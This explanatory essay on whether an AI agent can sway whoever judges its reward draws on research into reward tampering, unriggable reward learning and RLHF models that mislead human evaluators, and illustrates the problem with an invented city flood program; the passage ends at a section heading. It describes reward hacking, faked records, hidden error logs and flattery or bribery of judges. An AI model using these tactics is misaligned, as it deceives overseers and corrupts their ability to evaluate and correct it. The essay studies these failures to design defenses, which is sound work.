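# Independence of the resolver when AI rewards depend on later human judgment

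## What is a resolver, and when does an AI system's reward wait on one?

A resolver is the person, institution or program whose verdict fixes the reward or score of an AI system. Some verdicts need no judgment, such as who won a game of chess. But when an AI agent finishes a year of work for a city, somebody has to judge how well it did, and the agent has spent that year dealing with the city where its judges live. If it can raise its score by influencing those judges instead of doing the job, a training process that rewards high scores will reward that too. Roughly, a resolver is independent when the agent cannot raise its score this way. Auditors, referees and examiners have the same problem with the people they judge, and some of the remedies come from those professions.

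### Reward, policy, episode, horizon

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. At each step the system observes something, takes an action and may receive a numerical score, called the reward. Its policy is its way of choosing actions in each situation. The goal is a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards (Murphy 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*), and training moves toward it by making actions that led to high reward more likely. For a language model, the prompt is the situation and the response is the action, so the policy is the probability the model gives to each possible response (Liu, Shi and Sun 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

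An episode is one complete run of a task. It can be a single answer or a game of several hundred moves. "Horizon" has two senses. In textbooks such as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) it means the number of steps in an episode. Here it means how far into the future the rewards lie that training makes a system act for, and the two can come apart. Many training objectives shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the system maximizes the expected value of

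r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With one step a day and γ = 0.99, a reward on day 365 counts on day 0 for about 2.5 percent of its value. With γ = 0.999, it counts for about 69 percent. The episode lasts a year in both cases, but only the second objective gives the system much reason to prepare for a verdict at the end. Designers can also shorten the horizon, as *MONA* (2025) proposes, so that training doesn't teach a system long schemes for getting reward.

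### The resolver, its source and its rule

Forecasting platforms have had to define precisely who decides what, because people stake money or reputation on the outcome. Suppose a platform asks whether a river will rise above six meters at a certain bridge before June. The resolver is whoever declares the answer. The resolution source is the record or report the resolver consults, perhaps the national water service's gauge readings. The resolution rule is the text, fixed in advance, that specifies which facts lead to which verdict, including whether a brief peak counts or only a daily average, and what happens if the gauge breaks. Polymarket, where people bet on events, attaches rules to every market that name the source, the end date and the treatment of edge cases. It warns traders that the rules, not the title, determine the result. Metaculus, a forecasting site, also wants everyone to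 understand beforehand which outcomes will count.

For many AI systems, the resolver is a program that returns a result immediately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual cases as unit tests for code, proof checkers such as Lean for mathematics, database lookups for facts, and wins and losses for games. Such a program gives the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and "can't be flattered the way a learned scorer can," according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this sort of training. Its speed matters as much as its resistance to flattery. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for formal mathematics, started from about a hundred thousand human-made proofs and generated a hundred million more by working against a proof checker, which is more than any panel of mathematicians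 could have marked.

A program can still be wrong in ways that a learner can find. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) planted realistic bugs in checkers for mathematics, code and structured tool calls, and found that search and simple learning methods exploited the bugs to get high reward for incorrect work. If the evaluated system (the one whose reward or score depends on the verdict) can edit the unit tests, it can also replace them with a line that always reports success. It then controls its own resolver, no matter how impartial the original program was.

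Many tasks have no such checker. Liu and colleagues point out that politeness, safety and tone rarely have one correct answer, and that people find it easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. Standard training on human feedback therefore uses people's comparisons to fit a reward model, a second network that predicts which response people would prefer. People make these comparisons before anyone has acted on the response.

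Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement" and object that it keeps the system from discovering strategies better than the ones its raters already appreciate. They want rewards to come from consequences, such as exam results for a teaching assistant or a user's report that the cake was good. Designers also have a decent reason to wait because evidence from games shows that early judgment can mislead. In Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilization, *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) found that the current score often didn't match the eventual outcome, and that off-the-shelf language models had trouble spotting the misleading positions.

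### Verdicts that come later

The wait is shortest when the resolver is a user. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its model Composer partly on how users respond to its work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company serves a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights and, if tests show no serious regressions, ships the result. Most feedback arrives within an hour of the model suggesting an edit.

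The reward for a forecasting question takes longer to arrive. *FutureWorld* (2026), a training environment for forecasting agents, generates questions about coming events and asks the agent for probabilities. On the scheduled date, the software tries to retrieve the outcome and then fills in the reward. Although a program retrieves the outcome, the outcome itself may well be an official's or journalist's judgment.

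Research takes even longer to evaluate because a project's worth may not show for months or years, though a reviewer can judge its novelty the day it is proposed. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used citations as the later measure of a project's worth. They sorted computer science papers into five classes by citations per year, with 40 or more in the top class, and trained a reward model to predict the class from a paper's goal and idea. The model was right 48 percent of the time, compared with about 28 percent for GPT-5. They then rewarded an idea generator according to the class the model predicted for its ideas.

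The scientists who cited those papers had done so before the generator produced anything, so the generator could exploit mistakes in the reward model but could not influence the scientists. If an agent instead works on a research project for six months and reviewers then grade the project, the agent may be able to influence them, because they are still making up their minds while it works. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) argue more generally in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a system can tamper with its reward when it acts in the same environment that produces the reward.

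Ordinary training episodes are far shorter than a year. *KLong* (2026), a method for training agents on very long tasks, treats runs of more than twelve hours as infeasible to train on end to end, so it cuts them off at time limits that increase during training. A year is about 700 times longer. But a late verdict can matter even if it is not used directly as a training reward. Developers can train a predictor on it, as Kale and colleagues did, or use it to choose which system to keep. A system that learned to pursue high scores on short tasks may also keep pursuing them when its instructions mention a panel that will judge it at the end of the year.

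### From act to score: a flood program

In an invented case, a river city hands its flood-preparation program to an AI agent for one year. The agent has a budget and can hire contractors, schedule drain clearing and pump repairs, run evacuation drills, and write to residents and officials. At month twelve, three panelists appointed by the city council each score the program from 0 to 100, and the average becomes the agent's reward. Before the year began, the council adopted a rule that the panel must score how ready the city is for a flood of the size expected once in fifty years.

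The chance of such a flood during the program is about 2 percent, so the panel will almost certainly have to rely on indirect evidence instead of seeing the city tested. The agent's reward depends on a series of steps. An event happens, someone or something records it, the panel uses some of those records as its source, reads the rule and reaches a verdict, and the city converts the verdict into a score. The choice of judges also affects the verdict. The agent could influence that choice or any of the steps.

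| Link | In the flood program | Legitimate | Illegitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The actual state of drains, pumps and evacuation plans | Clear drains, fix pumps, rehearse evacuations | Protect the city by diverting water onto the next town |
| Record | Inspection entries, pump test readings | Install gauges; log failures along with successes | Enter inspections that never took place |
| Source | The database and reports the panel opens | Put the full records in order and give the panel access | Move failed tests to an archive the panel won't search |
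| Reading of the rule | What "ready" means | Ask the council, openly and early, to settle an ambiguity | Press officials in private for a reading under which sandbags in a warehouse count as defenses |
| Verdict | The three marks | Answer questions and hand over evidence, including the unfavorable kind | Flatter, bribe or threaten a panelist, or clear the panelist's own street first |
| Choice of judges | The council's appointments | Describe the expertise the job needs, if the council asks | Lobby for friendly candidates or get a critic removed |
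| Score | The averaging of the marks | Report an arithmetic error, whichever way it cuts | Edit the spreadsheet |

In the first row, the city hired the agent to change the event, so the objection is only to harmful means. A forecaster's job is instead to predict the strike, and causing the strike to make the prediction come true would be a kind of cheating. In every other row, the illegitimate act raises the score without changing the drains.

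Everitt and colleagues draw much the same distinction in reinforcement learning. They separate the intended reward, which tracks the task, from the observed reward, which the system receives, and look at where the two can differ. Their running example is a small grid in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, two tiles hold the settings for what each object is worth. The settings start out wrong, with rocks earning reward and diamonds losing it, and a visit to the user would correct them. The agent gets the most observed reward by tampering with the rule. It avoids the user, steps on the tile that makes diamonds valuable as well, and then collects everything. In another version, the agent does best by tampering with the record, filling its own camera view with fake diamonds and heading for the goal area. They also describe "feedback tampering,"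 where a system influences how people train or update the reward function, which comes closest to influencing the judge.

They add that nothing in the bare description of the grid marks one tile as part of the task and another as off limits. An action counts as tampering only if it violates a condition the designers were counting on, such as the agent leaving the settings alone. Likewise, in the flood program, whether the agent may invite a panelist to watch a drill depends on what the council intended, and if the council never considered it, there may be no right answer. This makes the verdict row the hardest to police, because honest evidence is also supposed to change a panelist's mind.

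Reward hacking means getting high reward through behavior that the designers would reject if they understood it. Tampering with the chain is one form, but an agent can also hack its reward while leaving the whole chain intact. If the panel's rule counted cleared drains, the agent could clear the thousand shortest ones and leave the main culvert blocked. All the records would be true, and the panel would be free of the agent's influence. Composer learned both kinds of reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues report that it exploited a gap in the reward rule by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. It also interfered with the record by emitting broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor was discarding those examples and the failures didn't affect the score. Cursor fixed the first problem by changing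 the reward function and the second by counting broken calls as failures. Neither fix would help much against a system that had learned to manipulate the user.

### What delay adds

Composer found these tricks even though its feedback arrived within an hour, so quick verdicts aren't necessarily reliable. A longer delay lets a system influence more of the steps between its action and its reward.

In its first month, the flood agent may not know who will judge it. By month six, the council has published the panelists' names, and the agent has perhaps written to one about a blocked culvert and to another about a drill at a school. By month ten, it could know that the engineer reads the pump data closely and that the resident mostly cares whether anyone answers the phone. It would have learned this by doing its job properly. Over the same months, it also has time to build goodwill, exchange favors,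 and shape the reports from which the panel will learn about the program.

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, makes this argument against Silver and Sutton. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could strap the tracker to a paint shaker, which takes little time to do. An agent rewarded for a user's Spanish after five years could amass money and spend some of it on tutors, or on bribing or threatening whoever gives the exam. Byrnes grants that rewarding agents over a one-hour horizon would ease the problem, but thinks it would lose the long-term planning that made such agents attractive. This seems right, at least for rewards that come only from outcomes, because an agent with the foresight to spend money on a culvert in March for a mark in December also has the foresight to spend it to influence a panelist.

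Waiting also helps the judges. A storm in month eight may show which pumps really work, and Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer coding tasks to be rarer but "crisper," because the user will be evaluating a complete outcome. To keep this benefit while limiting the agent's opportunities to influence the judges, the council could leave the verdict at month twelve and draw the panel by lot from a large pool in month eleven. The agent would still have a year to fix the drains but only a few weeks to get to know the judges, although it would have had the whole year to write the records they read.

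## What does it mean, formally, for a resolver to be independent?

The agent pays less attention to a flood panel that the council draws by lot in month eleven than to one the council names in month six. To say whether either panel is independent, we need a definition that leaves the agent room to do its job. The agent is supposed to affect its score by keeping the city's drains clear, but not to affect the standard the panel uses to score the state of the city. In reinforcement learning, such a standard is a reward function, which assigns a number to every way an episode could go. At the start of the year, the agent doesn't know exactly which reward function the panel will apply, and it has twelve months to find out or to interfere.

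*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) argues that an agent that will learn its values later has a motive to manipulate what it learns, because it already has some values now. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that a learning process should have if it is to resist this manipulation, "uninfluenceable" and the weaker "unriggable."

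### Two definitions

An agent and its environment exchange a fixed number of actions and observations, and the full record of the exchange is a history, h. The environment, μ, includes everything that determines how the world responds to the agent, including what a judge would answer if asked. The agent can't see μ directly, so it starts with a probability for each candidate environment and updates these as observations arrive. At the end, a learning process turns the history into a reward function R, or into probabilities P(R | h) if the history doesn't determine a single one.

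The process is uninfluenceable if there is some fixed assignment of reward functions to environments, P(R | μ), such that for every R and every h

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

In words, the environment alone determines which reward function is right. The history appears only in the last term, as evidence about which environment the agent is in. The agent's actions can therefore reveal the reward function but can't alter it.

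The weaker property concerns averages. Write e(h) for the expected reward function after history h, so that if two reward functions are equally likely, e(h) pays the average of what they would pay. The process is unriggable if, from any point in the episode with history g so far, the sum

Σ_h P(h | g, π) · e(h)

is the same for every policy π. The agent may still change which reward function it ends up with in a particular run. It can't push the average toward the one it would like.

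Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Substituting the first formula into the second gives an average of P(μ | h) over the histories that might follow g. That average equals P(μ | g) under every policy, so π drops out. Ordinary evidence behaves the same way. Someone who thinks there is a 30 percent chance of rain can choose which forecasts to read, but can't expect any choice to raise that estimate to 60 percent on average.

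### A child asks a parent

Armstrong and colleagues consider a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. The child can earn reward easily as a banker but only a little as a doctor. Whether the child can rig the answer depends on what the child believes about the parents.

If the child knows that the parents agree, but not on what, asking is uninfluenceable because the answer is already fixed and either parent will reveal it. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor," asking is riggable, because choosing a parent amounts to choosing a career. If the child instead considers all four combinations of answers equally likely, each parent has a one-half chance of saying "banker." The expected answer is then the same whomever the child asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because in the world where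 the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor," the child's choice of parent determines which career it becomes certain of, and no fact about that world settles which career is right.

The researchers then put the example on a grid of twelve squares. Money lies one square north of the agent's starting square, and a stethoscope lies one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east, and the agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that asks nobody stays half banker and half doctor, so the money is worth 5 to it.

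The experiment involved training an ordinary agent and a "counterfactual" agent, whose reward function is the one the mother would have named if the agent had walked straight to her. The true scores were calculated by treating the mother's answer as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its score by its own count | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
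| Mother "banker," father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then comes back for the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, "banker" or "doctor" equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the ordinary agent takes five steps instead of one to hear an answer it could already predict, because only the spoken answer makes it a full banker. This is a waste, since going straight for the money would have left it 0.4 better off both as a banker and as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads an optimal agent to accept a certain loss under every reward function it might learn, whereas any riggable process will do so under some relabeling of its reward functions.

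The ordinary agent can also predict when both parents would say "doctor," and it then stays away from them. Its true score of −0.1 is the penalty for one step toward money that a doctor has no use for. Similarly, if the flood agent suspected that the council would read "ready" strictly, it could avoid ever asking, without telling a lie.

In the third row, the agent asks the father because he is nearer. Half the time he contradicts the mother, and the agent then earns −0.3 for following his advice. That score depends on the researchers' decision to treat the mother as correct. If they had chosen the father, the ordinary agent's 5.2 would have been its true score. A designer can use the definitions to detect that an agent is picking its judge, but not to identify which judge it should have picked.

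### Unriggable and still upside down

An agent can reverse its task without changing its expected reward function. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it may choose to swap the rewards, so that it gets the point if the other side wins. Whether or not it swaps, its reward function has a 50 percent chance of favoring White, so the process is unriggable. Because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one, the agent will choose the swap.

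The flood panel could go wrong in the same way. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a big storm, and the council plans to appoint engineers if the storm comes and residents if it doesn't. The agent persuades the council to do the reverse. Engineers still have a 50% chance of judging the program, but now they judge it only if no big storm has tested the pumps.

Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, which one might hope would rule out such tricks. For any unriggable process, they can construct an uninfluenceable one that has the same expected reward function after every history. The construction may need a larger set of possible environments, and the set of all deterministic environments is always large enough. For the child who considers all four combinations of answers equally likely, the new reward function is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's if both parents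 would say "banker," and half of each if they would disagree. A child who hears "banker" from the mother could be in either of those worlds, and the average of the two functions is the banker's reward, as before.

Equal expectations lead to the same optimal behavior, so the chess agent's uninfluenceable counterpart also deliberately loses the game. The construction also produces reward functions that nobody wanted, such as one that gives a banker extra reward for failing at medicine. An uninfluenceable reward is therefore only as good as the assignment of rewards to facts, P(R | μ), which the definition does not constrain.

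*Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward* describes an AI that comes to grief over exactly this. It starts out more than 90 percent sure that forcing heroin on a person is bad. Then it learns how the person would behave with and without the drug, and the only candidate preferences that fit both predictions make forcing the heroin a good choice. The AI forces it. The predictions were true before the AI acted, and the AI couldn't change them. The mistake was in the step from behavior to preferences. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* makes the general point that preferences aren't simply facts about the universe, so a system needs assumptions that connect what people do with what they want. (Whose preferences should count after the system has changed them is a further problem.)

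### Three envelopes

Armstrong and colleagues use a thought experiment about an envelope to explain how to make a reward uninfluenceable. If a new agent is told to maximize the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, the reward is uninfluenceable, because the agent can't change the past. If it is told to maximize whatever reward someone will write there in an hour, the reward is highly riggable, because the agent can write its own. If it is told to maximize the reward that someone would have written there in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on, the reward is uninfluenceable again. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that message about what would otherwise have been there.

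The same trick works on any learning process. Choose a default policy π₀, such as doing nothing. For each environment, work out which histories π₀ would produce there and which reward function the original process would learn from them:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h)

The right side of the formula doesn't include the policy the agent actually follows. The counterfactual agent on the grid used this formula, with "walk to the mother" as π₀.

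Even the envelope from an hour ago is safe only if, as Armstrong and colleagues put it, the instruction "is properly obeyed." A system in training gets its reward from whoever opens the envelope, and a forgery can fool that person. *Reward function learning the value function* compares looking up what is right on a read-only list with looking it up on a list the agent can also write on, and warns that a read-only list can become writable in practice as the agent grows more powerful.

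The counterfactual envelope requires more of its designers, who must first choose the default. For the flood program, the default would have to be something like a competent official who runs the program and never meets a panelist. "Never switched on" doesn't work, because the council appointed the panel to judge the agent's work, and without the agent there might be no panel. In an earlier version of their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues suggested using as the default a policy trained in a sandboxed simulation to reasonable but less than human competence.

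Next, somebody has to estimate the judgment that the panel would have made in the imagined world. Everitt and colleagues think an agent can learn to do this if stable causal mechanisms produce the reward function and work the same way in the real and the imagined world. They add that this can take a lot of computation. A panel's standards are a hard case, since a year of dealing with an unusually attentive AI agent may change how officials think about flood programs in general. The panel's standard also has to be separated from its mark, because in the imagined world the panel would have marked a different city, one that the official had prepared. The council needs a mark that applies the standard from the imagined world to the city's actual drains.

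The council could get partway there by having the panelists mark a few dozen described cities before the agent starts work, and fitting a model to their marks. This resembles the envelope from an hour ago and a suggestion by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Everitt and colleagues discuss, that people write down their values, hide them in an envelope, and leave an AI to work out what they wrote. But whoever builds the model and applies it to the real city then determines the reward. This estimator is now the resolver, so the council has to ask whether the agent can influence the estimator. Forecasting is easier in this respect because a designer can sometimes make the imagined case real by scoring only forecasts that nobody has read.

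### Drawing the paths of influence

The formulas treat the environment as one block. Dividing it into parts helps show where an agent can influence its judge. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) does this with a diagram in which a square stands for the agent's decision, a special shape marks its reward, and circles stand for everything else. An arrow from one circle to another means that the first can affect the second. An arrow into the square means that the agent knows the fact at the arrow's other end when it decides.

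For the flood program, put the agent's actions on the left and its reward on the right. Between them go the weather, the condition of the city, the records, the rule, the panelists' opinion of the agent, and the verdict. The weather affects the city. The rule, the records and the panelists' opinion all feed into the verdict, and the verdict fixes the reward. Three routes lead from the agent's actions to its reward:

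- actions → condition of the city → records → verdict → reward
- actions → records → verdict → reward
- actions → panelists' opinion of the agent → verdict → reward

The council wants all the agent's effort to go through the condition of the city. Faked inspections and flattery both bypass it.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give exact conditions for when a diagram allows an incentive. An agent has a control incentive over a variable X if it could do better by setting X itself. If U is the reward and g is any rule for setting X, the condition is

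max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U when X follows g]

They call this positive "value of control." A diagram allows it whenever a chain of arrows leads from X to the reward, after one deletes arrows that bring the agent only useless information. By this test the agent has a control incentive over the weather, since it would benefit from canceling a storm that might expose a weak pump. Because the agent can't control the weather, Everitt and colleagues define a narrower "instrumental control incentive," which exists when the agent's decision would affect its expected reward through its effect on X alone. A diagram allows this only if a chain of arrows runs from the agent's decision through X to the reward. The panelists' opinion passes this test. The weather fails it, and so does the rule, because the council adopted it before the agent started.

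In these terms, a panel is independent if no chain of arrows runs from the agent's actions through the panel's standards to the reward. The method is attractive largely because designers can check this before they train anything. But they have to draw every arrow that exists. For example, if officials will discuss the meaning of "ready" with the agent in private, the diagram needs a separate circle for how the rule is read, with an arrow to it from the agent's actions.

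A missing path rules out an incentive, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible. The diagrams also can't rank incentives by strength, as *Agent Incentives* acknowledges. The panel drawn in month six and the panel drawn in month eleven have the same diagram because the agent can influence both, even though it has five more months to influence the first. Drawing lots late is therefore a sensible precaution whose benefit the diagrams don't show.

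### Influence without an incentive

Removing a system's control incentive doesn't necessarily remove its influence. In *Agent Incentives*, a recommendation system is rewarded for clicks, so it may get more reward by making users' opinions more extreme and their clicks easier to predict. *Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original opinions, so that changing those opinions doesn't increase its reward.

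Armstrong and Gorman object in *Counterfactual control incentives* with an example from mobile games. A game matches new players against stronger opponents who carry an expensive sword, so that the newcomers lose, attribute the loss to the sword and buy one. The designers apply the same repair by rewarding the matching system for the purchases players would make if they still ranked the items as they did at first. But matches also teach players about the game, and the system still earns reward through that knowledge. If players' knowledge and rankings tend to change together, the system can learn to behave just as if it were targeting the rankings.

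One reply under the post gives a case in which the repair helps. A site shows up to five posts in a row, and the visitor leaves at the first one they don't click. Each post about cats gets a click half the time. A first post about pandas gets a click only 40 percent of the time, but anyone who clicks it comes to like pandas enough to click on all the rest. Five panda posts get 2 clicks on average and five cat posts get slightly less than 1, so a system that maximizes clicks will show pandas and make visitors fond of them, while a system that ignores its effect on opinion will show cats. The reply also points out that if every available post changes people's minds, the repaired system will change minds too.

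The researchers behind the diagrams accepted that an agent without a control incentive over something may still influence it as a side effect, and said they added "instrumental" to the name for this reason. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) later separated incentives from intentions. An instrumental control incentive concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over a variable, while an intention concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy. The distinction matters for blame and perhaps for predicting what the agent will do next, but it matters less for the flood panel. If friendly site visits are the best way to inform panelists about the drains, an agent with no interest in their affection will arrange the visits anyway, and the marks may rise because the panelists enjoyed them.

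### Independence against correction

Suppose that in month four the council realizes that its rule ignores hospitals. If it can't amend the rule, the agent will spend the rest of the year pursuing a bad standard. If it can, the standard depends on what officials decide while the agent is dealing with them. Armstrong and colleagues conclude more generally that a process which people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable." They write that an uninfluenceable process requires designers to work out a great deal rigorously in advance, which is hard for people who turned to human judgment because they couldn't write the standard down.

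The counterfactual design makes the conflict worse in one respect. In their work on tampering, Everitt and colleagues note that an agent with this design may ignore a real update that people wouldn't have made under the default policy. Suppose people discovered the hospital problem only because the agent held an evacuation drill that the default policy would not have included. In the counterfactual world, nobody noticed the problem and the council amended nothing, so the agent has no reason to care about hospitals.

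Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that treats everything people tell it as evidence about what they really want. Its reward is uninfluenceable, so it has no motive to change the answer, and it would welcome the amendment as new information. But its designers have to specify how reliable each source is, and if they get that wrong, it may dismiss a sound correction or, in one of the paper's examples, average the advice of an expert and a fool. It might also want information badly enough to interrogate people by force.

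In their proposed compromise, the agent learns its reward function by an uninfluenceable process, but people keep the power to replace that process. At every moment the agent plans as if the current process will stay in place forever, so it has no incentive to prevent or cause a replacement. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, the simpler kind of agent that plans this way about its reward settings neither avoids the user nor steps on the tiles, and ends up gathering diamonds as intended. The drawback is that the agent doesn't prepare for changes to the process, even predictable ones. A flood agent of this type might commit its whole budget in March, the week before an amendment that everyone else expected.

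The guarantee also rests on assumptions that would not hold in a city. One is that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. But the council's rule is public, and contractors use it to decide which equipment to stock, so the agent could have a reason to influence the rule in order to influence the contractors.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, survey related methods that let a reward depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to change the event's probability. The event can be a designer's decision to replace the reward function. One method adds a compensating reward, so that the agent expects to do equally well whether or not the event happens. Such an agent won't lobby against the hospital amendment, but it also won't do anything to keep the amendment procedure working.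 Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, examines the highest-stakes version of this conflict, in which an AI system has an incentive to ignore or manipulate instructions to shut down.

Armstrong and colleagues left open whether there are compromise processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and to modify as they run. Their algebra suggests measuring "almost" by the difference between the expected reward functions under two policies. This difference is always zero in an unriggable process, but a council might accept a small one. If the most persuasive possible agent could move the panel's average by two points out of a hundred, and a year of honest work moves it by forty, the agent should put most of its effort into the drains. It would still gain from writing a letter to get the two points if the letter took no effort. A measure based on averages would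 also miss a swap like the one in the chess game.

The council could estimate part of the difference by appointing a second panel that the agent never meets and having both panels mark the program from the same records. Over enough programs, a consistent gap between their marks would indicate how far contact with the agent moves the verdict. The gap would not show the effect of records the agent had doctored, because both panels would make the same mistake.

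## Do models trained on human verdicts learn to sway the judge?

The flood agent could gain by influencing its panelists. Several studies since 2024 have found that training does lead models to use such opportunities, though the evidence from one of the earliest is weaker than it first appeared.

The cause is harder to establish than the behavior. Training might have reinforced misleading answers because the judges approved them, even if the model had not learned that anyone was judging. The model might instead have learned that its answers are graded and choose them to raise the grade. Or the judges might have been wrong themselves, and the model learned their mistake without influencing them. Better-informed judges would correct a mistake learned from earlier judges, but a model that chooses answers to raise its grade would exploit the new judges' weaknesses too.

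### Evaluators in a hurry

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train two models of about seven billion parameters each, which is small by today's standards. One model answered questions about long passages by picking one of two answers and arguing for it, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and the researchers already knew which outputs were right.

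| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs they approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; a model of how people judged similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions; a model of people's general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs; passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

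The models' true accuracy barely changed. In the top row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance at choosing between the two answers.

The programming model shows how this can happen. In a pilot study, evaluators usually checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. After training, its wrong programs could pass all of the evaluators' own tests, which the model had never seen. Its code was also more tangled, so reading it helped evaluators less. Evaluators spent slightly longer on each program than before the training (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't putting in less effort. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often when they were wrong.

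The question-answering results now look doubtful. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the training examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model never received the passage, so it had no means of checking whether an answer was correct. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the main thing left for it to learn was persuasion.

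Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general chatbot preferences, using full passages and a newer base model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but the reward hacking did not return, so the original effect seems to have depended on more than the shortened passages. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that they had limited the information by design, since human judges in earlier work hadn't seen whole passages either.

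The critics did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, where the cuts affected roughly a third of the problems. The programming result is therefore better supported, but still in some doubt. Together, the two papers provide little evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but they do suggest what happens when a system can't do the task and its judge can't check the work. A panel that has to assess a flood program in a dry year is worryingly close to that judge's position.

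### A judge who reads only the log

Judges who see part of what happened are the subject of a theoretical paper from the same year. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider an evaluator who compares runs of an agent by looking at a record of each. The evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened and prefers the run with the higher expected value under that belief. Training on these preferences finds the policy that looks best, and for any policy

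apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

If the policy that looks best to the evaluator has lower true value than the best policy, it must lead the evaluator to overestimate it more than the best policy or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation. When an agent gives up true value to avoid being underestimated, they call it overjustification. They prove that, if the same events always leave the same record, a suboptimal policy trained to look best to the evaluator must show at least one of the two.

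In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers on a user's computer and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. The evaluator sees only the log. If the agent runs the second installation normally, the log records whether it succeeded or failed. The agent can also add a few characters to the command to discard error messages, and a failed installation then leaves the same log as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers.

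Compared with stopping there, a visible failure costs 5 points. A hidden one costs 5 + r, because nobody knows to fix it. Suppose that an evaluator who sees nothing after the drivers thinks there is a probability p that the agent has hidden a failure. The silence then looks like an expected loss of p(5 + r), so hiding failures earns more than reporting them whenever

p < 5 / (5 + r)

If r is 1, honest logging is the better strategy only if the evaluator is more than 83 percent sure that a log with no errors hides a failure. Most people would not be that suspicious.

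More suspicion is only a partial remedy. Suppose the CUDA installation is so unlikely to work that the agent should stop after installing the drivers. A very suspicious evaluator would think the agent had stopped to hide a failure, so training favors an agent that attempts the installation anyway and logs the result. Or suppose an installation normally leaves no message when it succeeds. If the evaluator doubts that silence means success, the agent turns on detailed logs that the user would rather not have, but if the evaluator is trusting enough, the agent skips the installation and lets the silence pass for success. Under the same pressure, a flood agent might stage drills that photograph well and leave a culvert blocked because clearing it would produce less visible evidence.

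Designers can sometimes correct for this by modeling what the evaluator could and couldn't see. Lang and colleagues show that this recovers the right values in the example with the long logs. It can fail in the CUDA example because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so designers can't infer from people's preferences how much they dislike having the messages switched off. The theory also assumes that the agent can't alter how events turn into records, but the flood agent writes many of the reports that its panel will read, so it could influence the panel in a way that the theorem doesn't cover.

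### Users who can be won over

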